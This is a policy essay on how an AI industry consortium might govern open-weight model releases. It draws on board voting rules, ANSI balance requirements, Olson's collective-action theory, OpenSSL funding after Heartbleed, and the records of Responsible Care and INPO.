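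The division of seats in this example is assumed, but real arrangements lead to similar results. The table shows the two charters applied to a fund with eight Premier members and enough General members to fill every seat open to them. The last row counts only the Agentic AI Foundation board members whom Nalley mentions.

| Board | Seats | Held by top tier | Majority | Two-thirds | Votes needed to block two-thirds |
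|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-seat example | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Confidential computing charter | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenSearch charter | 13 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Agentic AI Foundation, early 2026 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

OpenSearch looks slightly better because its board also includes the chair of the project's technical committee and can invite one community member with no ties to any paying company. Eight Premier votes are then one short of the two-thirds needed to amend the charter. But the Linux Foundation's charter for OpenSearch explicitly allows the technical chair to work for a Premier member, which would give people from Premier companies the nine votes needed.

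These figures assume that everyone attends. Under both charters, a meeting is valid if half the representatives attend, and ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes at the meeting. On a twelve-seat board, six people could meet and four of them could pass a policy. A vote by e-mail requires a majority of the whole board.

The largest payers may disagree with each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same cloud customers, and a company that publishes weights has different interests from one that doesn't. If the eight Platinum members split evenly over the outside-tester rule, its supporters need three of the four Gold and Silver votes for a majority and all four for two-thirds, so the Gold and Silver members would decide the outcome. The largest payers control the result when they agree, which is most likely when a rule would burden all of them.

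### Why a higher threshold can make things worse

In the twelve-seat example, requiring two-thirds instead of a simple majority gives the smaller members no added protection, because the Platinum members still have enough votes to pass a proposal alone. It also makes proposals easier to block. Under majority voting it takes six votes to stop a proposal, since a tie fails, but under a two-thirds rule five are enough. Five Platinum companies that dislike paying for outside tests could defeat a rule requiring them even if the other seven board members wanted it.

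A high voting threshold makes existing rules hard to change. This may benefit the public in an industry that already has strict safety rules, because a temporary majority can't remove them. But if an AI consortium has not yet adopted a release norm, the same threshold makes it harder to adopt one, and a failed vote leaves each developer free to release models as it likes.

A foundation could require more votes to weaken a safety rule than to adopt one, say nine instead of seven. The eight Platinum members could still pass a rule they wanted, but they could not repeal it later without at least one other member. OpenSearch's charter already requires a majority for ordinary decisions, but two-thirds of the entire board and the Linux Foundation's approval for amendments to the charter. Such a change would be difficult because a board dominated by large payers would have to agree to limit its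 own power.

Both charters ask members to seek consensus before voting. In practice, this can let a single determined company delay decisions, as we would expect from Simcoe's results.

### The case for letting payers decide

There are good reasons to give large companies a lot of influence. They employ many of the people who know how to train a model for dangerous abilities or strip out its refusals. OpenAI's researchers developed much of the method a testing rule would use. A panel without such people could easily write a rule that engineers can't follow or can satisfy without effort. Large members also provide steady funding. OpenSearch's Premier members must commit for two years when they join and then renew annually, which helps a foundation plan its budget.

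A company is also more likely to follow a rule it helped write. If the largest developers vote against a norm and leave, the remaining members may have a stricter rule that covers hardly any important models.

Foundations also try to separate funding from technical decisions. In the OpenSearch fund, the paying members control the budget, while a separate technical charter governs the software. Nalley, the Agentic AI Foundation's board chair, describes a similar division, in which each project has its own governance and contribution rules. The foundation's working groups are open to members of every tier, and one of the first seven covers governance, risk and regulatory alignment. The foundation also says members can propose and chair new groups. An engineer at a small company could therefore draft a testing rule and gather support for it.

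The separation is weaker above the working groups, which send their proposals to the governing board and a technical committee. The committee has one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. Similarly, only Premier members of the confidential computing fund appoint voting members of its technical council. But the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch them, so an outsider could see who argued against a proposal, which isn't possible at a private board meeting.

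Technical independence would also not protect a safety norm, because it covers engineers' decisions about how software works. A requirement to delay a release or pay for a test is a policy for members, and under both charters the governing board adopts policies. The people with the strongest commercial reasons to object would therefore vote on the norm directly, even if engineers had drafted it freely.

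### The balance rule

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write standards, has long had rules against any single interest category, individual or organisation dominating the process. Organisations must follow these rules, set out in ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, to call a document an American National Standard. They must also seek out participants with different interests, typically producers, users and a general-interest group that might include academics or safety advocates.

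Under ANSI's customary test of balance, no interest category should make up more than one-third of the voting members on a body that deals with safety standards, or a majority on other bodies. In 1980, NFPA also limited each category to one-third of a panel, and PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development* reports that ANSI approved a later version of NFPA's process.

The limit for safety standards is one-third of the board, or four of its twelve seats. If all eight Platinum companies count as producers, they hold twice that. The board would also fail the looser test for other subjects, because eight is a majority. To comply, the foundation would have to give four of the companies' seats to non-producers, or enlarge the board to 24 seats and give the other sixteen to non-producers. Neither is easy for an organisation that has sold eight guaranteed seats. A more realistic option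 is a separate safety committee on which membership fees buy no places.

With four producers among twelve committee members, the other eight have exactly two-thirds of the votes and could adopt a testing rule over the objections of every producer. The producers could still use their expertise to block the rule, but they would have to persuade one other member.

The result depends heavily on how the companies are categorized. According to the Linux Foundation's 2025 announcement, the eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all develop large AI models, so if the category is "companies that develop large models", they hold five of twelve seats, which is over the limit. Only Google, Microsoft and OpenAI count as "companies that publish the weights of well-known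 language models", and three seats is within the limit.

The narrow category would also leave out companies that, like the steel companies, sell a rival to the product the rules cover. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free downloads, so it has a commercial interest in the rules for open weights even if it never publishes any. The safest course is probably to count every large developer as a producer, however it releases its models. Host platforms and cloud companies that earn money from open models would need their own category.

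Filling the seats not held by producers takes money. People from universities or small charities may not be able to spend weeks each year on unpaid committee work, and if the producers pay them, their independence becomes doubtful. A foundation could set aside a fixed share of all membership fees to fund these seats and let an outside body choose who receives the money. The foundation would also need to ask members about consulting work and other income, because a consultant who depends on one developer can easily sit as a "user".

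A consortium also does not have to follow ANSI's rule unless it wants its documents to become American National Standards. An official process does not guarantee balance either, since critics complain about company influence on Europe's AI standards too.

Even a balanced committee needs protection from the body above it. The panel that approved plastic conduit met the one-third limit, but a packed meeting overturned its decision. In both Linux Foundation charters, committees report to the governing board. If a two-thirds vote of the twelve-seat board could overrule the safety committee, the eight Platinum members could do so by themselves. A threshold of at least nine votes would require them to get someone else's agreement.

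## Why would members pay for safety that benefits everyone?

A consortium needs funding as well as a fair voting rule. If it requires members to test their models before release, someone has to pay to build the tests, update them as models improve and employ people who can run them. Developers that contributed nothing would benefit too, so each developer has a reason to let others pay.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group of self-interested companies will not pay for something they all want, even if they agree completely on what it is and how to get it.

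### A ten-million-dollar test suite

Suppose 20 developers could share a set of tests for dangerous abilities. The tests cost $10 million to build and are worth $2 million to each developer, so the total benefit is $40 million. If the developers split the cost equally, each pays $0.5 million and has a net gain of $1.5 million.

Now suppose one firm refuses to pay and the other 19 go ahead. The firm that refused still gets the full $2 million benefit. The others' bills rise from $500,000 to about $526,000 each, which is hardly enough to make them cancel the project. But all 20 firms have the same reason to refuse, and if they all do, nobody builds the tests. No firm will build them alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $2 million.

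The tests are a public good for these firms because once one firm benefits from them, nobody can feasibly stop the others from benefiting too. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Olson also worked out that one member will pay the whole cost if its own benefit is greater than that cost. Here the cost is 25% of the group's total benefit and each firm receives only 5% of that benefit, so no firm would pay for everything alone.

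### Olson's ways out

The tests can still get built if one member benefits enough to pay for them alone. Suppose a single developer gets $12 million of the $40 million benefit, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose after an accident. It gains $2 million by building the tests itself, and the other 19 firms pay nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

The large firm will probably build too little, though. If an extra biology module costs $1 million and is worth $3 million to the industry, the large firm's 30% share is only $0.9 million, so it leaves the module out, even though the firms together would have gained a net $2 million.

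Small groups are also more likely to fund a shared benefit. Suppose five firms each gain $8 million from the tests and pay $2 million for them. If one drops out, the other four must each pay $2.5 million, and they may well abandon the project. The firm that drops out therefore risks a $6 million net gain to save $2 million. Olson thought such groups could still succeed or fail, since each member may gamble that the others will keep paying.

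Many trade associations are small enough for this to matter. Olson cites a count of 421 associations in the American metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. In almost half of trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly half the costs. Leading AI developers are also few and rich, which favours consortia. Consortia don't need every developer to join. In the 20-firm example, six firms could build the tests for $1.67 million each and still gain more than they spend.

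Larger groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or punish those who don't. His best example is the American Farm Bureau. Farmers who joined in its early years got priority access to government-funded advisers, and membership reached 466,000 in 1921. The government then restricted how much the advisers could do for the organisation, and outsiders could get their help more easily. By 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the Bureau was winning more laws that farmers wanted. Olson attributed the fall mainly to members losing their private benefit.

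An AI consortium could reserve board seats, early test results or a safety label for its members. Reserving the tests themselves would make less sense, because outsiders' models would then go untested. A label with weak entry terms risks adverse selection, as happened with a safety programme in the chemical industry.

### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed money

The best-documented case of companies neglecting and then funding a shared safety resource is OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts traffic between computers. Companies of all kinds built products on it. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote in an April 2014 essay, reproduced by Zeus News, that donations came to about $2,000 a year. According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, that would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time for a library with more than half a million lines of code.

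OpenSSL also earned money from support contracts and consulting, though never more than $1 million in a year. Customers nearly always paid for something specific, such as a new feature or a government certification. Hardly anyone paid for reviewing or tidying the existing code, which would have helped every user. The project had one full-time team member, and Marquess thought it needed at least six.

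The companies behaved much as Olson would have predicted, but by Marquess's account the programmers worked on OpenSSL out of pride and a sense of responsibility.

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers steal passwords and private keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) estimates that it exposed 24 to 55% of popular encrypted websites. About 200 people donated a total of around $9,000 in a single week, mostly in amounts of $5 or $10.

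Corporate money arrived soon afterwards. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) named twelve companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Intel and Microsoft, as founding backers of a new fund. eWeek reported that the fund asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years. That is half the price of a Gold seat at the Agentic AI Foundation today. The first pledges totaled at least $3.9 million, according to O'Neill's *Facebook, Google pledge $3.9 million for open-source initiative*. Five more companies joined in May, and eWeek (2015) put total commitments at roughly $5.5 million.

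The Linux Foundation (2014) announced the fund's first grants, to OpenSSL and two other projects that much of the internet relied on. OpenSSL's grant paid for two full-time developers, and other donations paid for two more developers. The fund also commissioned a security audit of OpenSSL's code.

Walden found that code changes rose from about 46 a month to nearly 170. Between 2014 and 2016 the project found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, only five of them in code written after Heartbleed. It also adopted a release plan, required code reviews and met the 66 criteria for a badge the fund had created for good development practice. Walden checked the record up to the end of 2019 and found that most of the improvements had lasted.

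This is a good result for a few million dollars, but it comes from one project, and Walden's before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of the attention that Heartbleed also brought. The paid audit seems to have contributed little directly, since only one of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports credits the audit team. Meanwhile, Google made its own version of the code for Chrome and Android, so one large company was willing to pay alone for at least the parts it needed.

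The fund also didn't solve OpenSSL's long-term problem. OpenSSL (2023) described the money as a short-term measure and said that corporate sponsorship was still too small and unstable for it to hire anyone. Since 2020 its main income has come from support contracts, and just over 70 of them paid for eight full-time consultants in 2023. Customers get technical help, fixes for old versions or the use of a government security certificate, which are selective incentives in Olson's sense. Everyone else gets a better-maintained library for free.

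### Did the money solve the problem?

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also at the Linux Foundation, later took up this work on a larger scale. Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind share a parent company, so the money came from five corporate groups. Olson thought voluntary action was possible in groups of about that size.

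OpenSSF manages the money with Alpha-Omega, a sister project that had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. Amazon credits Alpha-Omega with helping to fix vulnerabilities in Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, and in the main library of Python packages. Because Amazon funds Alpha-Omega, its praise is much weaker evidence than Walden's measurements.

The xz backdoor of 2024 showed that much remained undone. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a small compression package found on most Linux systems, where someone had hidden code that could let an attacker in. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of Lasse Collin, who maintained the package unpaid in his spare time. Freund caught the backdoor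 before it reached most of the stable versions of Linux that companies run.

Ten years after Heartbleed, xz still depended on one volunteer, though much of the world used it. More money might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker offered free labour, which an overworked maintainer had good reason to accept. Paying a second maintainer would probably have made the attack harder. But a fund can help only the projects it selects, and few people would have made xz a priority.

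PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known, provided a more recent test. In October 2026 the project released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. According to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), follow-up work on a 2024 audit had found early signs of the problem behind one of them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, had paid for the audit. The PHP Foundation admitted that a shortage of resources and weak decision-making had played a part, and said that paid engineering time had made the repair possible.

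Companies now pay for shared security, with some good results. They still leave gaps, and in PHP's case taxpayers filled one. This fits Olson's view that states rely on compulsory taxes because voluntary payments fall short.

### Giving tools and accepting limits

These successes all concern money, labour and software. A release norm also requires a member to hold back its own product, which is a different kind of contribution.

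A donated tool often helps the donor. Google's free testing service, OSS-Fuzz, found at least nine vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, whose code Google used in its own products. The AI companies that funded OpenSSF in 2026 also had a direct interest, because AI systems were flooding volunteer maintainers with security reports. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have made similar contributions by donating tools. A donor loses little when a rival uses its tool, and may gain if the rival improves it.

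Developers that follow a limit on releases can lose business to a rival that doesn't. Suppose the 20 developers agree to wait two months before publishing a highly capable model, and each expects $1 million of new business from an immediate release. If they all wait, most of that business comes later. If one publishes at once, it could take up to $19 million from the others. By comparison, a firm that refused to pay in the shared-test example saved $0.5 million and cost each of the others about $26,000.

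Olson similarly distinguished lobbying groups from companies that jointly restrict output to raise prices. A lobbying group welcomes new members because they share the cost without using up the benefit, and it can usually manage without a few of them. Companies restricting output need almost everyone to take part, because one holdout can expand and take the gains. A holdout can therefore demand a large reward for joining. In an AI consortium, the last big developer to accept a waiting period might ask for an exemption for its next model.

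The comparison with price-fixing is inexact because price-fixers want a higher price, while a release limit is meant to produce safety, which one company can enjoy without leaving less for others. But a careful developer may lose customers to a less careful one, just as a price-fixer may lose them to a rival that undercuts it. A single outsider's release could also cause the harm that everyone else had held back their models to prevent.

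The Core Infrastructure Initiative asked its backers for $100,000 a year and did not restrict their products, so its success is weak evidence that the same companies would delay or cancel a model. Better evidence would be a member that waited because a consortium's rule required it, while a competitor went ahead. Z.ai's two-week delay is a close example, but Z.ai chose to wait without such a rule.

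Shared tools can still make a limit easier to accept. If a consortium supplies the tests and trained staff to run them, the outside-tester rule becomes much cheaper for small developers to follow. But members have to accept the delay while they wait for the report.

### Choosing a friendly judge

Companies can also avoid costly rules by forum shopping among standards bodies. Lerner and Tirole (2006) modelled this mathematically in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. In their model, the owner of a technology, called the sponsor, first picks a body to certify it. The bodies differ in how much they favour the sponsor over the technology's users. The chosen body examines the technology and gives its verdict, and users then decide whether to adopt it. The sponsor can also offer users concessions, such as cheaper licences.

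The sponsor would like the friendliest body, but users know which bodies are friendly and discount their approval. So the sponsor picks the friendliest body whose approval users will still believe.

As a simplified example, suppose buyers adopt a model only if they think it is at least 80% likely to be safe. They expect 60 of every 100 models from one developer to be safe, and 76 of every 100 from a developer with a better reputation. Every certifier passes all the safe models, but some certifiers also pass unsafe ones. The table shows the share of approved models that would be safe.

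| Certifier | Unsafe models it passes | Weaker reputation (60 in 100 safe) | Better reputation (76 in 100 safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | A quarter | 86% | 93% |
| Lenient | Half | 75% | 86% |

The developer with the weaker reputation has to use the moderate certifier, because buyers would not trust the lenient one's approval of its models. The other developer can use the lenient certifier. If the moderate certifier closed, the first developer would have to use the strict one or offer buyers something extra. In Lerner and Tirole's full model, too, sponsors with a limited choice of certifiers must make more concessions than they would like.

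*The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007), by Benjamin Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, tested these ideas using data on the policies of dozens of standards bodies. Bodies that were friendlier to sponsors asked them for fewer concessions and tended to have higher-quality standards, as the model predicts. The link between friendliness and concessions was weaker where sponsors had only a few bodies to choose from. The study found correlations, mostly in rules about patents and licensing, so it can't show that companies shop for weak safety rules.

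The model also assumes that the users who judge a certificate are the people who gain or lose from the technology. This is reasonable for a wireless standard, where a bad choice leaves the buyer with a poor product, but less so for open weights. If a criminal uses a downloaded AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital had no part in choosing the model or its certifier. A business that wants a cheap and capable model may not care how strictly anyone tested it for hacking. Buyers' scepticism, which the theory relies on to keep certifiers honest, could then be too weak.

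### Do more AI bodies make lenient approval easier to find?

On this reasoning, the growing number of AI bodies is somewhat concerning because it gives developers more choice. The bodies may also adapt to attract members. *Forum Selling* (Reilly and Klerman, 2016) describes how this happens in courts. When plaintiffs can choose among many courts, judges who want more cases have a reason to make the law friendlier to plaintiffs. A consortium that depends on membership fees has a similar incentive to ask less of its members, especially if its largest payers might leave.

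There is a good case for having several bodies, though. A single one would be a more valuable target for capture, and a developer that it treated unfairly would have no alternative. Several bodies can also compete by being strict. In the example above, the developer with the weaker reputation gains nothing from the lenient certifier, so it has a reason to seek a stricter one. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation can't always improve on such private choices and that partial regulation can make things worse, although their conclusion depends on users caring about what the certifier checks.

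Competition of this kind needs demanding customers who can tell the bodies apart. Government purchasers, insurers and large cloud companies might be such customers, because a serious incident could cost them a lot. They would need to know which models each body had examined, which tests it had used and how often it had refused approval. Publishing refusals helps customers judge how strict a body is, because a list of approvals alone doesn't show whether it ever rejects a model.

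## Did self-regulation change conduct in other industries?

A consortium funded by membership fees has a reason to be lenient with its members, but it might still improve their conduct. The American chemical industry provides the best evidence. Since 1987, all but its smallest plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners belong to the industry's self-regulation programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

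### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the company later had a leak at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The whole industry's reputation suffered. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

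The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Companies had to take part to stay in the association. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds them only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the association also wanted to show legislators it could police itself and so avoid costlier regulation. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

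Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Companies had to set up certain procedures and employ certain specialists, but they chose their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox point out. Members assessed their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

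These rules fail most of the tests for a binding norm, but supporters had some reason to expect results. Executives met often and could embarrass a lagging company in front of its peers. Members also shared techniques, some of which reduced waste and saved money. If peer pressure is enough, an AI consortium could do without penalties.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

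When Responsible Care began, its members polluted more than similar non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. Members cut emissions at about the same rate after 1990 as before, while non-members began cutting theirs faster, perhaps because the programme drew critics' attention to them. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by almost half over the period, so members could point to real progress even though Responsible Care may not have contributed to it.

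When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others. The study is decent evidence that the programme didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

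Members' poor starting record is only partly a case of adverse selection, though it is often cited as one. The association had about as many chemical producers in 1988 as in 1990, so most of the dirtier companies were already members before Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join afterwards or that clean ones left. The programme seems to have given existing members with poor records the benefit of its good reputation. Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003 and argued that a credible threat of expulsion stops bad performers from using membership to hide their poor performance.

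A harder problem is that members may differ from non-members in ways the data don't record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by looking for factors that push a company to join without affecting the plant under study. For example, if local politics force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow to join. When Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants that became members for such reasons with plants that didn't gives a better estimate of membership's own effect.

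The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions.

That figure is sensitive to the data and method. An earlier draft used 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that learning to run one plant more cleanly doesn't help a company's other plants, which seems doubtful for some techniques. But neither version found a meaningful reduction.

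### Fewer accidents, and fewer inspections

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The estimates differ more than fourfold, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even at the lower estimate, the savings would be $180 million a year.

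Companies may have had more reason to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its own staff and gets into the news, while neighbours bear much of the harm from the emissions. Responsible Care may have worked where members already had their own reasons to improve. For open-weight models, this suggests that a loosely enforced consortium could, for example, more easily improve security against theft of unreleased weights than persuade members to delay a profitable release.

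Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members also received fewer planned safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections don't depend on a plant's recent performance, so membership itself probably led to this relief. If members had fewer accidents, inspectors may have been right to spend their time elsewhere. But a pollution regulator that relaxed its oversight because of Responsible Care would have been making a mistake.

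### Outside auditors arrive

By 2002 the law required 75% of what the original codes had required, up from 13% in 1988, so following the codes added less and less to members' legal obligations. Outsiders had also lost confidence in a programme in which companies assessed themselves. The association announced that independent, accredited firms would audit every member. The system started in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

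*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how members' and non-members' emissions changed after certification became compulsory for members in 2005. On average, it found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither study can rule out a small benefit.

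The most likely explanation is that the auditors examined management systems. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, certification required companies to have a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress. It didn't require a particular level of emissions, so an auditor could honestly certify a heavily polluting plant if it had the right procedures for managing its pollution.

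An AI consortium could repeat this mistake. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a release committee, a written risk policy and a trained safety team without ever testing the model. The outside-tester rule is better in this respect because the tester examines the model itself.

### The case for audits from ISO 14001

Audits of management systems have had better results elsewhere. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment, and sites must pass an outside audit to be certified. In a 2005 study of about 3,700 American facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities complied better with government regulations. They suggest that audits discourage deliberate violations, while the standard's procedures catch those that happen because nobody on site knew the rule.

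In separate work the same year, they also found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than others. Michael Toffel found the same in 2006 using a different method. However, in a 2005 study, Andrew King and co-authors found no link between certification and lower emissions. They treated a certificate mainly as evidence that a company was working on its management system.

These results suggest that examining systems does not by itself explain why the Responsible Care audits failed, since the association modelled its certification on ISO 14001. One difference is that companies generally chose ISO 14001, often to satisfy customers, whereas the association imposed Responsible Care certification on all its members at once. Companies that volunteer for an audit may already intend to improve, and researchers can correct for this only imperfectly. A certificate that all members must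 hold also does little to distinguish careful members from careless ones.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear utilities set up a stricter form of self-regulation after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Later that year, partly in response to the presidential commission on the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to which every American nuclear utility belongs.

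INPO inspects how members run their plants, using its own staff and engineers on loan from other utilities. In the early 2010s it visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2026 with a section by INPO, puts the institute's permanent staff at about 305 and its budget at about $110 million, most of it from members' dues. Utilities were also due to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. INPO's standards often exceed federal requirements.

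After an inspection, the team briefs the utility's chief executive, and the utility receives a written report and an overall numerical score. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain themselves to their peers. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, describes the effect by saying he always knew how the company's two reactors were doing but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

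Unlike FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, INPO can't fine anyone. If a utility doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. This would be more serious than losing a place in a trade association, because it could affect the utility's insurance. Utilities that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the industry owns collectively, have told INPO to share its inspection reports with the insurer, which checks them for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

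Nuclear plants also have a regulator, the NRC, which can shut them down. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that the utility has not already reported, it must make sure the NRC hears about it. By 2000, INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown order, according to King and Lenox.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute's early years, Joseph Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but that it depended on the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives left in 1988.

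### How good is the evidence for INPO?

The year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years in a row. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO's Jeff Place said the industry had beaten its yearly targets for reducing events that could lead to serious accidents. Just under 70% of plants needed only INPO's lowest level of attention, against a goal of 90% by 2030. In its 2026 assessment, the NRC placed no reactors in its three worst performance categories.

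It's hard to know how much INPO contributed to this. All the utilities joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also became more demanding after 1979, and utilities had strong commercial reasons to keep expensive reactors running. Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. Researchers have therefore tested Responsible Care, which did poorly, far more rigorously than INPO, which people usually cite as the success.

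INPO's secrecy makes the problem worse. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders, and they try to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, spent years seeking reports that INPO had given the NRC in confidence, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. Critics have a strong point, because people who live near a plant can't see its score and outsiders can't check whether low scores predict trouble.

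INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that engineers admit more to colleagues than they would to the public. That is plausible, and the NRC publishes its own inspections, which partly makes up for the secrecy. Outsiders also have some power over INPO's accreditation of training programmes, because three of the five members of each accreditation panel must come from outside the nuclear utilities. If an AI consortium copied INPO's confidentiality without a regulator like the NRC, the public would have to rely on the members' word.

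### What the better programmes have in common

| Programme | Who checks | What they check | What may follow a failure | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The member | Progress on management practices | Expulsion, in theory | No reduction in pollution compared with non-members; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Accredited auditors | Management systems | Loss of certificate | No clear effect on emissions or accidents |
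| ISO 14001 | Accredited auditors | Environmental management systems | Loss of certificate | Better legal compliance; mixed findings on emissions |
| INPO | Its staff and engineers from other utilities | How the plant runs | Pressure on the chief executive and board, suspension, action by the NRC | Large improvement, with no comparison group |

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that effective programmes share outside pressure (from campaign groups or the threat of regulation), impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care had plenty of forums from the start and added impartial checks in 2005, but no one has been able to measure much effect from those checks. This suggests that outside pressure matters most, though four programmes are too few to prove it.

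Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the role of the law more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). Under an American policy, companies that find and report their own environmental violations can receive lighter penalties, and some of them promise to keep policing themselves. Short and Toffel followed facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones kept that promise. Facilities were more likely to keep it when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

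So a regulator seems to help more by inspecting companies routinely than by extracting promises from those already in trouble. Companies with poor records most need to change, but their promises are the least reliable, so a consortium that relies on good intentions will do the least to change them.

### Hostages of each other

Utilities put up with all this because, after Three Mile Island, they believed that another bad accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Rees's title refers to this shared risk. Under American law, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance.

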